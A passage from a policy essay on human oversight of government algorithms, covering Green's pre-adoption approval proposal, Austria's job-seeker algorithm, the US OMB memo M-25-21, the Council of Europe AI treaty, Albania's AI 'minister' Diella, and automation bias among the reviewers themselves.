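Despite the criticism of human review, Green accepts automation in some cases. Where a trustworthy algorithm applies a clear rule, Green would let it decide almost alone, and warns that too much human involvement could make the decisions worse.

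The second question is how well people and the algorithm will work together. Developers test this first in a laboratory with members of the public, which is a quick and cheap way to find problems, and then with the professionals who will use the algorithm. The agency may use the algorithm only if the results suggest that these professionals can supervise it and that decisions improve. The agency also needs a plan for monitoring how they use it afterwards, because the way judges use risk scores has changed over time.

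In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and waits for approval. Green offers two models. One is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the city council's approval to use surveillance technology, and the council discusses their reports at a public meeting. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the American procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how the final rule responds to them.

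These models give the public different amounts of power. The council in Cambridge can vote no, whereas a federal agency can usually adopt a rule over public objections once it has responded to them. The main check on the agency is a court's review of whether it took the comments seriously. Cambridge's is the better model for a drafter who wants elected representatives to decide.

Both stages come before adoption, and Green does not specify what result would end an approval. A drafter should add a rule for ending it, such as having the approval lapse after three years, or as soon as human overseers catch less than a set share of the errors planted to test them.

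### Testing the proposal on Austria's job-seeker algorithm

Green points out that Austria's public employment service promotes its job-seeker algorithm as objective and precise, but calls it only a "second opinion" when critics bring up its limitations. The agency can then take credit for the algorithm when it works and blame an adviser when it doesn't.

Under Green's proposal, the agency would first check for forbidden uses, and this use would probably pass. The need for discretion is harder to judge. An algorithm may be good at predicting whether somebody will find a job within six months. But the agency could give the most help to people with the worst prospects, or to those a training course would help most. A prediction can't settle that choice, so the decision about help belongs in the right-hand column of the table.

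The agency could try to show that the algorithm deserves trust by comparing its estimates with what happened to past job seekers, separately for men and women, age groups and nationalities. But those people had already received help. For example, a woman who found work after a course counts as a success, although she might have stayed unemployed without it. An algorithm trained on such records could predict employment well and still direct courses away from the people who need them.

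Suppose the agency tests how well advisers supervise the algorithm by having them assess old files whose outcomes it knows. Advisers working alone misjudge 25 of every 100 job seekers, and the algorithm alone misjudges 15. When advisers see the algorithm's estimates, they correct three of its errors but wrongly change four correct estimates, leaving 16 errors.

With the algorithm, the advisers make 16 errors instead of 25, but they do not improve on the algorithm's own decisions. Green requires evidence both that the algorithm helps and that people can supervise it, so the agency would have to reject the algorithm and go back to 25 errors. It would be better to let the agency admit that its advisers do not protect against wrong estimates and ask the legislature to approve the algorithm with other protections, such as an appeal.

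Whether people with poor prospects should get more help or less is a political question. Under Green's proposal, the agency would have to answer it in writing before advisers could use the algorithm, and the legislature would then debate it. The Austrian litigation largely passed over this question and centered on data protection law and the advisers' authority.

### American federal agencies

The United States has adopted part of the first stage. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. It excludes national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices. Senior Pentagon officials review autonomous weapons under a separate procedure.

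AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on rights or safety. The consultancy ML Strategies lists access to education, housing, insurance, credit and employment among the areas covered. Unlike the EU rule on "solely" automated decisions, this definition can apply whether or not a person supervises the decision, so an agency gains less by having an officer sign off on it. But an agency could still argue that the officer's own judgment was the principal basis, which would again let it avoid the rule by involving a person.

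Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that covers the expected benefit, the quality of the data and the risks to civil rights. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs the assessment to accept the risk. The agency must also train and assess the staff who operate the system, monitor how it performs, and offer human review and appeals where appropriate.

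Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document this. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI. This is the memorandum's best feature, because most laws on human review only specify who must review a decision and allow the system to keep running if nobody reviews it properly.

The exceptions are broad, though. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Small, temporary pilots are exempt if that officer certifies them. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and normally publish a summary, so outsiders can at least see how often agencies grant them.

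M-25-21 lacks two important safeguards that Green proposes. It requires training for operators but does not expressly require a test of whether they catch the system's errors, and it does not require approval from anyone outside the executive branch. The public can send feedback where the agency considers that appropriate, but the memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce its requirements. It also requires agencies to enable trained officials at the "lowest appropriate level" to accept the risk, whereas Green wants the agency's leaders to be accountable for the choice.

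The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration and kept much of it. In IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, described it as a refinement of existing practice. That continuity is encouraging, but the next budget director could rescind the practices as easily as this one rewrote them.

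### Proposals for public benefits

CDT and a network of benefits advocates wrote proposals for welfare agencies. Their paper, *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), argues that the best way to limit harm is to ask first whether an algorithm suits the situation, and to avoid it if not. It also recommends that supervisors have the power to suspend a system or end its use, and that agencies give reviewers dedicated jobs, with time to analyse a decision and support for overturning it.

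Their main addition to Green is that people who receive benefits should have a say in whether an agency adopts a system, how engineers design it and how staff supervise it. A recipient of home care may know that a form has no box for a condition that gets worse at night, which a statistician testing the model might never discover. But recipients would not have a vote, so an agency could listen to them and still buy the system.

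Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban admit that research gives little guidance on what supervision should look like in a benefits office. They still state that human oversight improves outcomes and limits bias. They cite Green for this, although Green concluded that people mostly cannot provide such oversight. They also advise monitoring whether supervision works, and this advice is sounder than their assumption that it does.

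### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Framework Convention on AI would turn some of these ideas into international law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. Governments that join must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf (Council of Europe, 2024). For other companies, each government can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". The treaty does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

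Several of its duties concern institutions more than individual reviewers:

- Governments must assess whether uses that they consider incompatible with human rights or democracy need a moratorium or a ban.
- They must have risk management measures that require testing before first use and after significant changes, where appropriate.
- People whose rights a system may significantly affect must get enough information to contest a decision and, where appropriate, the use of the system itself.
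- Independent bodies with enough powers, expertise and resources must oversee compliance.
- Governments must seek to have important questions about AI considered through public discussion, as appropriate.

The right to contest the system itself is closest to Green's position. It would let a job seeker in Austria argue that the agency should not use the algorithm at all, not only that it got one estimate wrong. But phrases such as "where appropriate" let each government decide how much to do. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the available negotiation documents and found that the drafters had lowered the level of protection during the negotiations.

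The treaty was not in force in late October 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only one ratification. The EU ratified on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026), after the European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101 (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the required three.

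Portfolio's Hungarian analysis *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* ("Signing is easy, complying is harder", 2026) suggests why governments hesitate to ratify the treaty. Ratifying may require a parliamentary vote and new domestic rules. Once the treaty is in force, a conference of its members would also interpret it and monitor compliance, and could gradually build shared expectations. A government that has only signed gets the good publicity without that scrutiny, although it must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose.

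### Albania's AI minister

Albania signed the treaty in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), nine months after its prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system as a minister. The system, Diella, began as a virtual assistant that helped people get documents from a government website. Rama then put it in charge of public procurement, a frequent source of corruption scandals. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reported that Diella was to manage and award all public tenders, and that the government had given no details of how people would supervise it.

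Diella's actual role seems to have been smaller. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* notes that the government would not delegate procurement to Diella alone. Respekt's *Ministryně bez těla a bez emocí*, a Czech magazine article from 2026, says that Diella does assess tenders. But in *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated notice from the Media and Information Agency, the economy minister describes bringing AI into procurement as a goal for the following autumn.

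In November 2026, the government presented a new central purchasing system. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that the system would use AI to analyse risk and prepare documents, and that Diella would manage a virtual file on each business so that bidders no longer have to collect paperwork. Rama announced a second AI system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that he promised the process would remain "manually auditable", so that losing bidders could check every page.

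This promise matters more than the ministerial title, because a losing bidder knows the market and has a strong motive to find a mistake. But finding one helps only if a person can cancel the award, so the law should name that person and set a deadline for bidders to object before the winner starts work.

Giving an avatar the title of minister makes it less clear who answers for a bad contract. Parliament can question a human minister, and voters can punish the minister's party. An avatar has no career to lose, so Parliament can't usefully hold it to account. In practice the responsibility has to fall on Rama, who made the appointment, and on the officials who set the criteria and run the software. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. Whether or not it was, people drafting laws can avoid the problem by requiring that a named person hold each public power, even if software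 does most of the work.

Rama praised Diella for having no personal interests, but the people who made it may have some. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, reported that the agency that created Diella was under investigation over rigged tenders, according to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*. Although the investigation doesn't prove that anyone tampered with Diella, it is a good reason for someone independent of the agency to examine the criteria before a system awards a contract.

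### Ceding political decisions to AI

Diella also raises the broader question of whether people should ever hand political decisions to AI, even if it becomes far more capable than they are. It helps to separate AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, because a decision can be life-critical without being political. A self-driving car may have to brake without asking anyone, but its passengers keep their say in how their country is run. Many public decisions fall between the two. Scoring one bid for a road looks like a task, while setting the criteria for every road contract is a large part of governing. An agency could also delegate a hundred tasks one at a time, each for a good reason, until its officials no longer made any decision that mattered, even though nobody had voted for that result.

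An AI system's accuracy doesn't settle what the goal should be, in bail decisions or in other policy. An elected body can ask a system which policy would reduce waiting times, but if it also lets the system decide how much waiting times matter, voters lose their say over the goal. They would lose it even if AI judged better than officials do, in which case people who favour ceding decisions can argue that insisting on human control wastes money and lives.

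A legislature that wants to keep political decisions with people could reserve for itself the power to set an AI system's goals, make every delegation to AI expire unless legislators vote to renew it, and have an auditor report how much its agencies have delegated in total.

### Slow approval and weak expertise

Approval takes time, and delay can do harm. If a new system would prevent 1,000 wrongful benefit refusals a year, six months of hearings would cost 500 families money they were owed. Suppliers also update AI models often, so an approval in March may be a poor guide to the version in use by June.

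A legislature can reduce these burdens. OMB tells agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks, and small pilots can produce evidence while the review continues. When a system is updated, the agency could rerun a fixed set of tests and seek new approval only if the results worsen or the system's purpose changes. The remaining burden is justified for systems that could do widespread damage. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for about three years, and a few months of public questions about its method beforehand would have been a small burden by comparison.

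Legislators also know little about machine learning, and many would struggle to spot the problem with Austria's training records. They can decide how many wrongful refusals are acceptable, or whether a system serves a purpose that voters support, without understanding all of its code, but they need someone to tell them what a test failed to measure. An audit office with its own engineers could run the tests and explain the results in plain language. Without one, a committee would have to rely on the agency that wants the system, and the committee's approval could become another nominal review.

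### Capture

Agencies and suppliers stand to gain more from approval than most citizens do from refusal, so they will put more effort into influencing the reviewer. Under M-25-21, the reviewer works for the same agency that wants the system and may want a promotion there. An elected body is more independent but also faces lobbying. New York's legislature repealed its own rules on automated decisions before they took effect.

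Advisers who review individual cases can also come under pressure. In Polish job centres, some managers forbade them to override the system. Influence over a single approval can do more damage, because the approval covers every case, but journalists and opposition parties can watch one approval more easily than thousands of conversations between managers and advisers. Publishing the full test results helps them do this. An expiry date on the approval also helps, because a captured committee would have to vote in public to keep a bad system running, rather than simply doing nothing.

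### Officials who rely on AI themselves

Automation bias could also recur at the level of institutional oversight. An agency may use a language model to draft its justification, and legislators' staff may use another to summarise the resulting 400 pages. The committee would then be relying on one AI system's summary to check another's output.

American states including Maryland and Texas are building their AI rules around inventories, impact assessments and human review. Spatola worries that officials who rely on AI may complete this paperwork while their judgment weakens. Spatola recommends testing whether people still detect a system's failures after using it repeatedly, and monitoring for over-reliance after deployment.

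The same test would work on the reviewers. An auditor could plant a serious error in a practice report, such as a fairness test that leaves out women over fifty, and see whether the committee's staff find it. Banning AI would probably make the review worse, because a good model may notice a gap that tired staff miss. It makes more sense to have staff write down their own concerns before they read the model's summary, and to have legislators question the agency's officials in person. If the officials can't explain without help why the agency needs the system, they have not yet justified it.
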